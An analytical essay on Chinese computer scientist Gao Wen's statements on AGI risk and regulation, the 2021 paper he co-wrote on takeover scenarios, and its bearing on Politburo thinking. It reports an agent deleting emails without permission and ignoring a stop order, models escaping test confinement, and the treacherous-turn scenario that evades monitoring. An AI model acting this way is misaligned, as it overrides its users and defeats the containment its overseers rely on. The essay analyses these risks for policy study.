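The conclusion begins with "if", so it doesn't depend on premises 1 and 2, but they matter for deciding whether to worry about it. Liu and colleagues illustrate premise 1 with the rising sea, an image they credit to Tegmark's book, but they don't argue that AI will ever be able to design AI. They assert premise 2 without an argument or a citation.

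Premise 2 could easily be false. Suppose AI first doubles its ability in 12 months. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings will fit into 24 months. But if each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements come first, ten doublings will take more than 1,000 years. The authors say that later stages of development will be more efficient, which favours the fast case, but they do not consider whether improvements will also become harder to find.

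The 2021 paper largely omits premises 3 to 5, which are central to Bostrom's argument. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Betz (2017) maps the reasoning of Bostrom's book, with these three premises supporting the prediction of a takeover. He traces the power to control resources to chapter 6, and the independence of intelligence and aims (the "orthogonality thesis") and the shared pursuit of resources ("instrumental convergence") to chapter 7.

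Liu and colleagues come closest to premise 3 when they say that AI may gradually replace people in all kinds of activities, and to premise 4 when they say that AGI might have moral standards of its own. They say nothing like premise 5. Without that premise, an AI with strange aims might just prove theorems and harm no one.

They argue for premise 6 in the passage on principals and agents but give little reason for the other premises, so their conclusion doesn't follow from what they have written. A reader has to get the rest of the argument from *Superintelligence*.

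The 2021 paper also states the conclusion more strongly than Bostrom does. On Betz's map, catastrophe is "a plausible *default* outcome" of an intelligence explosion. The paper says "inevitably", and its Chinese wording (必然是造成确定性灾难) is at least as emphatic. But "default" limits the claim to what happens if nobody prevents it. The paper then urges people to look for countermeasures and design a "controlled intelligence explosion", with initial conditions that lead to desired or at least acceptable results. These lines closely follow the opening of Bostrom's ninth chapter, again without a citation.

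The authors don't ask whether people should avoid setting off an intelligence explosion altogether. Betz finds arguments on both sides in Bostrom's book. Slowing the development of machine superintelligence would put off an existential risk, but society may not prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way, so starting early could leave more time to get ready. The authors also don't return here to Zhou Zhihua's advice against active research on strong AI, which they cite in their introduction.

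### Where the paper contradicts itself

Liu and colleagues list autonomous consciousness as a danger and then recommend research that might produce it. They write that meta-learning could help AGI to "learn to learn" and develop autonomous consciousness as people do. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that they use the term in two senses. In the recommendation it seems to mean the human ability to learn from a few examples, and elsewhere something closer to awareness of one's situation and a tendency to escape control.

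The Chinese text gives this reading some support by putting the recommended consciousness in quotation marks, but it uses the same term (自主意识) in the heading about the danger. The paper does not defend its recommendation by arguing that AGI will become conscious in any case and that a human kind of consciousness would be the safest. That argument would not be very reassuring, since people also deceive and disobey each other.

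Their distrust of early tests is easier to reconcile with their reliance on monitoring, because a test before release has to predict how a system will behave, while a monitor only has to catch bad behaviour when it happens. A bank can watch its cashiers without first proving that they are honest, but it knows what theft looks like and can call the police. People might not recognise a harmful plan by an AGI far beyond their understanding, and in Bostrom's version of the treacherous turn, the AGI would wait to act until people couldn't stop it. Monitoring is therefore less promising for the kind of system the authors fear most than for weaker ones.

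The conflict with value loading is more serious. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning both select systems by how they behave during development, but the authors say this behaviour is a poor guide to how a system will behave later.

The paper concludes that people should keep AGI to passive service and not let it learn on its own initiative. Yet it introduces AGI as "autonomous intelligence" and expects it to make more and more of its own decisions. The Chinese sentence about passive service begins with the privacy of human society, so it is narrower than it first appears. If it means only that AGI should not collect private information unasked, there is no contradiction. If it applies to everything AGI does, it conflicts with meta-learning, which the paper recommends partly because it lets AI acquire new knowledge automatically. Even a controlled intelligence explosion would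 also be hard to achieve with a system that is not allowed to learn for itself.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has been more open about this difficulty. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him as saying that machines can't become intelligent if they obey people completely, and need some freedom and initiative. The 2021 paper promises both control and ability, but if Zhang is right, people have to decide how much control to give up to make machines more capable.

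### A neglected subject in China

Liu and colleagues complain that China lags behind the international frontier on the *anquan* (safety and security) of AGI. They write that Chinese researchers and companies mostly focus on developing AI and rarely consider why AGI needs safeguards.

Their complaint is stronger than their foreign comparisons, which don't show that other governments had done much about AGI. They credit OpenAI with a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, though most of its authors then worked at Google or at universities. They also mention an American commission on AI that was mainly concerned with national security, and a European expert group that they describe as a way for the EU to gain influence over the rules. But Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, agrees that the subject was new in China, and writes that the country's leading scientists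 began to raise such concerns publicly only around 2020.

As a remedy, the authors call on scientists around the world to combine their strengths and share their results on AGI, and they cite a 2018 declaration by 25 European countries as an example of such cooperation. They also want China to train more of its own researchers, as well as entrepreneurs who can market the technology. These measures would help people build AGI as well as protect against it. The authors complain that safety research is neglected, but they don't say how to make it grow faster than the rest of the field.

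Sheehan reports that Chinese universities published much more technical work on the safety of advanced AI after ChatGPT appeared, but that the leading companies had published relatively little as of August 2024. Huang Tiejun's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has not become a major producer of such research either, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*.

Greater attention to the risks of general AI has not always led to greater alarm. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that people could lose control of AGI. The think tank gives this danger a medium-to-low priority because it considers it unlikely in the near term. This considered judgement about timing differs from the neglect criticised in the 2021 paper.

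### How analysts have used the paper

Western analysts often cite the paper to show that Chinese scientists worry about catastrophe. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, treats it as a notable early example. He says its arguments are "not especially novel", and the reference list supports this. He focuses instead on Gao's influence among scientists and officials, including the Politburo lecture. He also writes that the authors expect catastrophe unless people take sufficient countermeasures, which is a fair reading of "default".

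*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses the paper as a stage in Huang's thinking, names none of its other authors, and judges it much more harshly. The essay calls the paper meandering and perhaps conceptually confused, and doubts that it is a serious attempt to set research directions. The contradictions support much of this criticism. But a seven-page article for engineers and planners could hardly do more than introduce the subject, and some of the confusion comes from compressing a long book.

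The two readings also use the same text as evidence about different men, and Sheehan's depends on Gao having meant what he signed.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the sentence about catastrophe as their first Chinese example. They attribute it to scientists in Peking University's computer science department and don't mention Gao. They were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not try to describe the debate over how likely those risks are. So their collection can show that the concern exists in China, but not how common it is.

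They conclude that experts in the two countries seem to share an understanding of some of the dangers, and cite Chinese discussion of "intelligence explosions" as an example. The only Chinese statement they quote that uses the term comes from the 2021 paper. That paper draws heavily on *Superintelligence*, so the agreement is partly because people in both countries had read the same book.

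## What has he said about risk and regulation since ChatGPT?

In 2023 Gao warned under his own name that AGI could endanger human survival, but he left the warning out of his 2025 People's Daily article. When he returned to the subject in 2026, he accepted limits on AI systems that might change their own goals but opposed limits on AI progress itself. He has not proposed slowing AI development in any of his known statements.

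### Two levels of danger in 2023

In the 2023 article, Gao describes different dangers for each kind of general AI. He says GAI, which includes ChatGPT, has already caused ethical and data-security problems, so he wants closer supervision of it. He says AGI may bring "risks to human survival" (人类生存性风险), which require even stricter prevention.

Gao doesn't describe how AGI would endanger anyone. The 2021 paper outlined one way this could happen, in which a machine improves itself and stops obeying. Gao argues instead from what people don't know, pointing out that the workings of large models are unexplained and that the world knows little about building a safe AI system.

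Not knowing how something works doesn't by itself make it dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. Gao's argument also requires that the system be powerful enough to do lasting harm, and that we can learn little about future models by testing today's. His definition of general AI as a machine that can do everything people can do roughly implies the first premise, since such a machine could also do what the most dangerous people do. His claim that large models develop abilities nobody expected gives some support to the second.

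He asks for research on how large models work, on "safety and value alignment" (making a system's aims match what people want) and on ways to control the risks of general AI. He also wants officials to assess those risks and adjust China's general AI strategy accordingly. This could include slowing down, but he doesn't say so or specify what finding would require it.

### What changed in 2025

In the 2025 article, Gao discusses risk in one paragraph, the last of his six groups of recommendations. Parts of it are edited from sentences from 2023. The request for research still begins with how large models work, but it no longer includes alignment, and "strategies for controlling AGI risk" is now "strategies for controlling risk".

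| Subject | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Present problems | Ethics and data security | Data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property |
| Danger from AGI | Possible threat to human survival | Not mentioned |
| Risk assessment | Of AGI, so that China can adjust its strategy | Of AI in general, to keep its development "safe and controllable" |
| Research | How large models work, safety and value alignment, control of AGI risk | How large models work, control of risk |
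| Style of regulation | Flexible, with technology used to regulate technology | The same |
| Law | New laws, standards and legal responsibilities | Not mentioned |

Gao also no longer gives his reasons for worrying, which were that large models are hard to predict and that little is known about building safe systems. He tells the newspaper's readers that scientists should study how the models work, but not that the lack of an explanation might be dangerous.

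The change is partly due to his terminology. In 2025 Gao no longer distinguished AGI from GAI, so he had no separate category for the greater danger. But this doesn't explain why he dropped alignment, since developers also try to align existing chatbots.

### The regulation he still wants

In both articles Gao calls for "agile governance" (敏捷治理), meaning flexible policies that leave room for institutions to develop. His reason in 2023 was that new applications and business models were appearing quickly. Agile governance works well when people can detect a harm early and repair it. For example, if chatbots leak personal data, a regulator can tighten the rules after the first few cases.

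Learning from cases works badly for a threat to human survival, because there may be no second case. In 2023 Gao asked for both flexible rules and strict prevention, without saying which should take priority if they conflicted. The conflict is much weaker in his 2025 comments on privacy and copyright, because officials can correct mistakes in those areas.

He also keeps the slogan "using technology to regulate technology" (以技术监管技术), again without an example. He could mean a program that scans a chatbot's answers for illegal content, or one that checks an agent's commands before they run. Some automation is unavoidable, because people could never read everything that chatbots write. But if the monitoring program is itself a large model, nobody fully understands it either, which is a good reason for the research on basic principles that Gao requests in both articles.

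### Three uses of anquan

Gao uses *anquan* (safety or security) in at least three senses. When he writes that little is known about building an *anquan* AI system, or pairs the word with value alignment, he means safety from dangers posed by AI itself. When he writes about data *anquan*, or about protecting AI from attack and malicious use, he means security against people such as hackers. When he says that Huawei's chips give Chinese companies an *anquan* guarantee, he means that the companies depend less on foreign suppliers.

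The 2023 article uses one phrase, 安全保障 ("*anquan* guarantee"), in both the second and third senses. In one passage it refers to the supply of chips, and in another it covers protection from misuse and attack. The number of times Gao writes *anquan* is therefore a poor measure of how much he fears AI. In 2025, for example, he used it in a remark about smarter traffic systems making travel safer.

The difference matters for policy because a measure that provides one kind of *anquan* may not provide another. Using a Chinese chip protects a laboratory from an American embargo, but it doesn't make the model running on the chip easier to control.

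The first use is hard to find in the 2025 article. Gao comes closest when he says he wants to keep AI development "safe and controllable" (安全可控). "Controllable" could refer to control of AI systems here, since he uses the stock phrase for independence from foreign suppliers separately. But he has just listed data security, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and a reader would naturally take him to mean those.

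### OpenClaw and the limits he accepts

In March 2026 Gao spoke to the state broadcaster CCTV about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and files. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】工程院院士高文：OpenClaw用戶應注意防範潛在網絡安全風險* (2026), he said that such tools made it much easier to start a business, but that responsibility for security was unsettled because they were open source. He warned users about cybersecurity and said that internet platforms offering similar assistants must take responsibility and assess the risks.

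A year earlier, in People's Daily, he had mentioned only the benefits of open release. The two positions are compatible, but his solution is partial. A platform can take responsibility for the assistants it offers its customers, but no one is clearly responsible for a copy that someone downloads, modifies and runs at home.

Gao's reported remarks are about cybersecurity, but agents like OpenClaw also raise the problem of control. According to etnet, one user told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing without permission. It deleted hundreds of emails and kept going after he told it to stop. In an audit by ShanghaiTech University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenClaw passed 58.9% of the safety tests overall and none of those on misunderstood intentions. When an instruction was vague, it filled in the missing details and acted without asking.

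Gao addressed control more directly at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong, in September or early October 2026. The Russian news site Sia.ru, which relayed his remarks from the South China Morning Post and the news agency TASS, described him as a member of the state's strategic advisory committee on AI. He said development was the main thing and concerns alone should not lead to restrictions that hold AI back. In his view, regulators should concentrate on making systems reliable and trustworthy, and restrict only those that might exceed their design parameters or change their own goals.

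The remarks were translated into Russian, so his exact words are uncertain. The journalists present them as an answer to fears of losing control of AI, but the quoted words refer only to "concerns" in general. Still, a system that changes its own goals is one of the things alignment research is meant to prevent. Gao evidently still considered loss of control possible, and this is the closest he has come to a red line in his public statements.

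The line is hard to apply. If exceeding the design means doing anything the developers didn't expect, it covers every large model, because Gao includes unexpected abilities in his definition of one. If it means breaking out of the environment in which developers have confined a system, some leading models have already crossed the line. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said in September 2026 that some frontier models had bypassed their confinement during safety tests and gained unauthorised access to outside systems (Global Times, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*). Restricting those models would mean restricting some of the most advanced AI, and Gao didn't want to restrict progress.

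Other Chinese scientists are willing to go slower. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush and lead humanity into irreversible danger. He doubted that the usual method of aligning chatbots using human feedback would work on superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) introduces extracts from the interview by mentioning an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence.

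Gao may also have rejected a slowdown because it could leave China in second place. This is a guess, since his reported remarks don't mention it. American AI companies were calling for a slowdown while the United States was ahead, and President Trump said he wanted to keep that lead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, said China was concerned that others might use "security" to restrict its technology.

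### Why did the warning disappear?

The 2025 article is about half as long as the earlier one, which may explain why Gao cut his proposals on law. But lack of space is a poor explanation for removing alignment and AGI from the request for research. That saved only about 20 characters out of roughly 5,000, and he or an editor added a new sentence about global governance.

The newspaper series is a better explanation, because an article about Xi's statements had little room for a danger that the published account of his 2018 speech doesn't mention. People's Daily printed Zeng's warning a year later, so it did not ban the subject altogether. But Zeng was giving his own opinion in an interview, which allows more freedom than a commentary on Xi's thought.

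The enthusiasm that followed DeepSeek's release of its model in January could have had the same effect. Gao's article ends by urging readers to seize an opportunity that won't come again, and talk of extinction would have undermined that message. Even so, members of the national legislature and its advisory body called in March for more regulation to prevent abuse of AI, according to China Daily's *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (2025). Abuse is closer to the everyday problems that Gao still discussed than to the survival risk he dropped.

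He may also have changed his mind. His remarks in Hong Kong count against the idea that he had stopped believing in loss of control, but they suggest a change of emphasis. In 2023 he wrote that China should give equal weight to development and *anquan*, whereas he now put development first. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman repeated the call for equal weight in September 2026, when it was still the official position.

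His draft for People's Daily would show whether he or an editor made the cuts. If no other scientist's article in the series mentioned extreme risk, the format was probably responsible. His talks to specialists would be the best test of his own opinion. If he kept warning them about risks to human survival throughout 2025, he had only adapted his article to the newspaper. If he warned them in 2024 but stopped everywhere after January 2025, DeepSeek or a real change of mind would be a more likely explanation.

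The series is the most likely explanation on present evidence, since Gao discussed loss of control again at a governance forum. This support is limited, because by then well-publicised incidents had made the danger much harder to ignore.

### The first to reach strong AI

Gao claims in both articles that whoever first achieves a breakthrough in strong AI will control future development. He adds in 2023 that China will be at a disadvantage in global competition if it falls behind.

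The claim fits badly with his warning about survival. If people can't control strong AI, the country that builds it first won't control the future either, so Gao has to assume that someone will have worked out how to control it by then. He also doesn't explain how the winner would stay ahead. DeepSeek's success suggests that followers can catch up cheaply, at least with models well short of AGI. He could answer that strong AI would improve itself faster than anyone could follow, a scenario described in the 2021 paper, but such an AI would also be the hardest to control.

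An example with invented numbers shows how his claim discourages caution. Suppose two countries each choose whether to develop strong AI carefully or rush. Being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect 60. If only one rushes, it is sure to be first but has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it can expect 70 and the careful country 14. If both rush, the chance of catastrophe rises to 50% and each can expect 30.

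Each country does better by rushing, whether the other is careful (70 instead of 60) or also rushes (30 instead of 14). Both therefore rush and get 30 each, although they could have had 60 each if both had been careful. But if being second is worth 80, each does better by being careful, whether the other is also careful (90 instead of 70) or rushes (56 instead of 45).

Only the harm from losing has changed, and Gao is telling officials that it would be very great. This gives them a reason to neglect the prevention he asks for in the same article. He could reply that a leading country has more say over safety rules, and that China would have to accept other people's rules if it came second. That is a fair point, but a lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful.

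The countries could also agree not to rush. Zeng told People's Daily that building the first superintelligence might not need international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He wanted an international body with the power to act. Gao's 2023 recommendations on cooperation cover technical standards, intellectual property, joint research and exchanges of talent, but not AGI. In 2025 he wanted China to take part in and lead global AI governance, but he didn't say what the rules should be.

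### International statements and proposals for law

There is no public evidence that Gao has signed an international statement on extreme AI risk. The best-known ones with Chinese signatories come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of five meetings between 2023 and 2026 whose founders include Yao Qizhi and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) names three Chinese experts who attended the March 2024 meeting in Beijing and helped draft its statement on red lines: Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang. Gao is not among them, nor is he among the participants named in Tsinghua AIR's account of the April 2026 meeting in London, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Both lists are partial, so he may still have signed a statement.

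He would probably agree with part of the London statement. Its signatories warn that within a year, people with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities of states, which is a more serious version of his concern about OpenClaw. They also want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability above which a model must be tested, and delayed if necessary, before its release. They consider this especially important for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them.

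Gao has asked platforms to assess risks but has not publicly proposed delaying a release. His objection to restrictions based on mere concern suggests he might resist a delay. But he could consistently accept a limit based on a model's measured abilities, since that rests on more than concern.

He makes his most detailed proposals on law in the 2023 article. He asks for laws and standards that cover the development and use of AI and make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. He also wants ethical rules, protection against attacks, and a system for evaluating and monitoring AI, with a role for experts, social organisations and ordinary citizens. He proposes no penalties or new agency, and none of these proposals is specific to AGI.

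As a deputy to the National People's Congress, Gao can also raise AI risk and regulation formally. He can submit a suggestion that the responsible department has to answer, or introduce a bill with 29 other deputies. No bill or suggestion from him on AI risk or AI law is publicly known, though many suggestions remain unpublished. In March 2026, the month of the legislature's annual session, etnet reported his remarks on OpenClaw and identified him as a deputy, but he made them in an interview, not a formal proposal.

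## How much do his views reveal about what China's leaders believe?

Some observers infer that China's leaders probably take strong AI seriously, because they chose Gao, who does, to explain AI to them. An anonymous essay that the newsletter ChinaTalk published after the Politburo's second AI session, in April 2025, makes a similar argument about risk. Its author points out that both scientists who have lectured the Politburo on AI had spoken openly about its dangers, citing the 2021 paper in Gao's case. The author suggests that Xi's chosen experts resemble Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, deep learning pioneers who warn about advanced AI, more than Yann LeCun, who plays down the danger.

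The same author also provides some of the best reasons to doubt the inference.

### Why the Politburo might have chosen him

According to ChinaTalk, Party functionaries pick the lecturer and then work with him until the lecture suits the leader's priorities. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The article concludes that the organisers want an expert who will deliver exactly what Xi expects.

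If Gao prepared in this way, the text of his 2018 lecture would be good evidence of what the leaders wanted to hear, but nobody has published it. His later writings did not go through those rehearsals, so they are better evidence of his own views than of the Politburo's.

The dates also weaken the inference, because the 2021 paper appeared more than two and a half years after the lecture and Gao published most of his other known views on general AI even later. The organisers may have known his opinions privately, but they had simpler reasons to choose him. He was a senior academician who already advised the government on its 2017 AI plan, and ChinaTalk's author presumes that the session was meant to clarify how officials should interpret that plan.

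The choice of Gao is evidence about the leaders' beliefs only if leaders who took strong AI seriously were more likely to choose him than leaders who didn't. Suppose there was a 50% probability that they took it seriously, and that doing so made them 1.2 times as likely to choose him. His selection then raises the probability to 1.2 / (1.2 + 1), or about 55%. To raise it to 80%, taking strong AI seriously would have to make them 4 times as likely to choose him, which would be a reasonable estimate only if the organisers had selected lecturers largely for their opinions on strong AI.

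The choice of Zheng Nanning as lecturer in 2025 raises the same problem. He helped found an institute of AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1986 and later started a competition for driverless vehicles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. In *Forum*, a 2025 DigiChina collection edited by Graham Webster, Helen Toner of CSET calls him an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition. She sees the choice as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in language models or AGI.

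Gao also came from computer vision, so by her reasoning his selection would count against the inference. But a lecturer's field is a poor guide to what he thinks about. ChinaTalk's author reports that Zheng, for example, has long said that one of AI's three great challenges is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour.

### What Xi took from the 2017 plan

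The fact that China's leaders heard Gao's lecture does not show that they agreed with it. Xi's speech is the only published evidence of what they concluded from the 2018 session, and parts of it clearly predate the lecture.

In DigiChina's translation of the speech, Xi attributes AI's progress to mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks and neuroscience. He then lists five new characteristics, beginning with deep learning and ending with autonomous operation. Both lists appear in the same order in the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, fifteen months before Gao's lecture, so whoever drafted the speech evidently worked from the plan.

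The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* reported that Zhang Lifan, a Beijing commentator, took Xi's remarks at the time as a sign of Xi's belief in self-reliance. Self-reliance is a prominent theme in the speech, but strong AI does not appear in the published account.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the opposing case. It concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but argues that his call for disruptive breakthroughs presupposed an ambition to develop AGI. It also quotes the 2017 plan, which made mathematical models and theory for general AI (通用人工智能) a research goal.

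If this reading is right, the leadership had adopted the goal before Gao spoke, so it need not have come from his lecture. But the quotation is weak evidence that the leaders were interested in human-level machines, because the Chinese term is ambiguous.

### The Politburo statement of April 2023

The Politburo came closest to discussing Gao's subject at a meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023. It called on officials to take the development of general AI seriously, create an ecosystem for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks.

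The meeting took place four and a half years after Gao's lecture but only five months after the release of ChatGPT, which explains the timing much better. Gao may have advised someone before the meeting, but his 2023 article can't have influenced it, because he wrote the article afterwards and cites the meeting.

Gao also built his recommendations around the Politburo's statement, and he follows its three points in order when he introduces them. He first asks for forward-looking research on general AI, then for better conditions for innovation, including talent, hardware, software and open-source work, and finally for risk assessment and governance.

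The Politburo's sentence, as Gao reports it, does not include his distinction between AGI and GAI, his warning about human survival or his claim about the first country to reach strong AI. His article therefore shows how a well-placed scientist interpreted the statement, which may not be how the Politburo meant it.

### Before and after the second AI session

Gao's People's Daily article appeared on 24 February 2025, two months before the Politburo met to study AI again on 25 April. ChinaTalk's author suggests that preparations for the session may have begun in January, after DeepSeek's success. If so, Gao and the organisers could have been responding to the same events, and the article may not have previewed or influenced the session.

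Much of the language the two texts share is older than both. Several of the phrases appear in Xi's June 2024 speech to a national science conference (reprinted by the Beijing Institute of Technology, 2025).

| Subject | Gao | Official account of April 2025 | Earlier official wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Use the "new whole-nation system" (2025) | The same | Xi, June 2024 |
| Companies | Strengthen their leading role in innovation (2025) | Company-led innovation | Xi, June 2024 |
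| Chips and software | Closely coordinated domestic hardware and software (2023); domestic substitution (2025) | An "autonomous and controllable" system of hardware and software that work together | Xi named chips and basic software as bottlenecks, June 2024 |
| Computing power | A national network with more Chinese equipment (2023, 2025) | Overall planning of computing infrastructure | "East Data, West Computing" programme |
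| Risk | "Safe and controllable" development, flexible regulation (2025) | "Unprecedented" risks; laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Xi asked for laws and for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, 2018 |
| Strong AI | The world is moving towards it (2023, 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by Xi in 2018 |

The best evidence that Gao might have influenced Xi concerns chips and software. Gao called in 2023 for domestic hardware and software designed to work together, and Xi called for much the same in 2025. But many Chinese engineers would have given this advice under American export controls. In Webster's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads Xi's remark as a direct response to those controls and to the fear of falling behind.

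Gao and Xi also use similar adjectives. Near the end of the article, in the Chinese text reposted by the industry news site Laoyaoba, Gao hopes for "healthy, safe, fair and orderly" AI development worldwide. In April Xi used all four words about China's own AI and added "beneficial". The words are so common in official Chinese that this overlap proves little.

On risk, Xi went further than Gao had two months earlier. According to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, Xi's reference to unprecedented risks was his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to that time. Xi also asked for faster work on laws, a subject Gao had dropped, and for emergency response, which Gao had not mentioned. If Gao had been the main source of the leaders' concern, his article would probably have expressed it more strongly. He may have held back because he was writing for a newspaper series, but then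 the article is a poor guide to what he was telling the leaders.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, point to other precedents for the new measures, including ethics guidelines from 2021 and a revised emergency plan from February 2025. They consider it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed the risks of the most advanced models.

Analysts disagree most about what the silence on strong AI means. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concludes in the same forum that China expects to compete with the United States by using AI rather than by racing to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation reads Xi's demand that China seize the opportunity and win the advantage as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, whose view falls between these two, thinks officials would accept AGI if it were economically useful and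 had basic safety mechanisms.

The account of the session doesn't settle this disagreement, because a government would pay for chips, data and basic research whether it wanted AGI or only better factories and hospitals. Jamestown's later evidence has a similar weakness. The article treats the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" policy as a commitment to AGI, but the passages it quotes are about agents, scientific models and new kinds of companies.

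The leaders also learn about AI from other people. Four days after the session, Xi visited a centre for large-model start-ups in Shanghai and joined young researchers discussing the "autonomous evolution" of the next generation of AI agents, according to a Xinhua report in the Beijing Institute of Technology's study guide. Xi had therefore heard of this technology by the end of that week, although, as Toner points out, the Politburo's account doesn't mention it.

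### Who reads Gao's articles

The study guide also shows how Gao's 2025 article reached people in the Party system. The Institute's propaganda department issued the guide to Party branches on 30 April 2025, for the political study of all staff and students in May. Gao's article is the first of three optional readings. The twelve compulsory items mostly cover Xi's speeches and activities, and include the official account of the April session.

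The required work therefore covered Xi's position on AI but included nothing by Gao. Gao's sentence about the transition from weak to strong AI was in the optional articles but not in the account of the session.

Gao's article competed with others for a place in universities' study materials. Beijing Normal University's weekly reader of 12 May 2025, for example, reprinted a different People's Daily article from the same series, on developing large models. Yang Xiujun, a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, had already explained Xi's statements on AI in a 2024 journal article, which sorted them under headings such as strategic opportunity, ethics and people's livelihoods.

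In the bulletin that reprinted Gao's 2023 article for political study, the article follows Xi's speech commemorating Mao Zedong. Inclusion in these collections shows that Party organisers considered the articles suitable, but not how many people read them or whether any readers made AI policy. Lectures to ministries or provincial governments, or advice given through the strategic advisory committee, would reach officials more directly, so what Gao has said on such occasions would be better evidence of his influence than the reprints.

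Official statements spread without Gao's help. Zhejiang University of Science and Technology included the account of what was evidently the April 2023 Politburo meeting as the second item in a study pack dated 23 May 2023, months before Gao's article came out.

### Adviser or commentator?

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy doesn't all come from Xi, and that scientists and other thinkers help to inspire and frame it. This is the general case for taking Gao seriously as an influence. Matt Sheehan, who calls this the "world of ideas", also emphasises Gao's influence when he discusses the 2021 paper.

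Gao can also affect policy on computing power through his laboratory's work on the national network, without giving a Politburo lecture or writing a newspaper article. But officials can value his expertise in this area and ignore his views on strong AI.

A study session can also influence policy for years. According to ChinaTalk, a ministry's 2021 blockchain guidelines quoted a 2019 Politburo session. But officials quote the leader's remarks, so a lecturer's idea is much more likely to spread if Xi repeats it.

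There is better evidence of influence in the case of the phrase "public good". Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and a group that included him used the phrase again in a 2024 statement in Venice. In April 2025 Xi called AI an "international public good". Singer believes Xi borrowed the idea from international discussions of AI safety.

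ChinaTalk's author finds this plausible, but notes that the meaning changed. Xue's group meant that reducing the dangers of AI benefits everyone, while Xi was talking about the benefits of the technology itself. Even when leaders use an expert's phrase, they may not adopt the belief behind it.

For Gao, the equivalent would be his line about the world passing from weak to strong AI, or his distinction between GAI and AGI. Neither appears in the published accounts of the two AI sessions.

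There is more evidence that Gao takes phrases from the leaders. His 2025 article borrows from Xi's 2018 speech. The 2023 article is less closely tied to Xi's words, but it borrows from the State Council's 2017 plan. In it, Gao describes AI as "the new focus of international competition" and says the main developed countries treat it as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. Both statements appear almost word for word in the plan.

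On present evidence, Gao mostly restates settled policy when he writes about self-reliance, industry and international competition. His opinions on strong AI are more his own, so they can't simply be attributed to the Politburo. People's Daily did print his prediction about strong AI in a 2025 article in a series on Xi's thought. Its editors must have considered the prediction acceptable, but that is much weaker than official agreement.

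Xi's own statements are better evidence of what he thinks than Gao's are. On 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. State television summarised the speech as a reflection on AI's opportunities and the challenges of governing it, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026).

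The question suggests that Xi takes the idea of thinking machines seriously enough to raise it before an international audience. It doesn't show that he believes in strong AI, because a machine could think in some sense and still fall far short of human ability.
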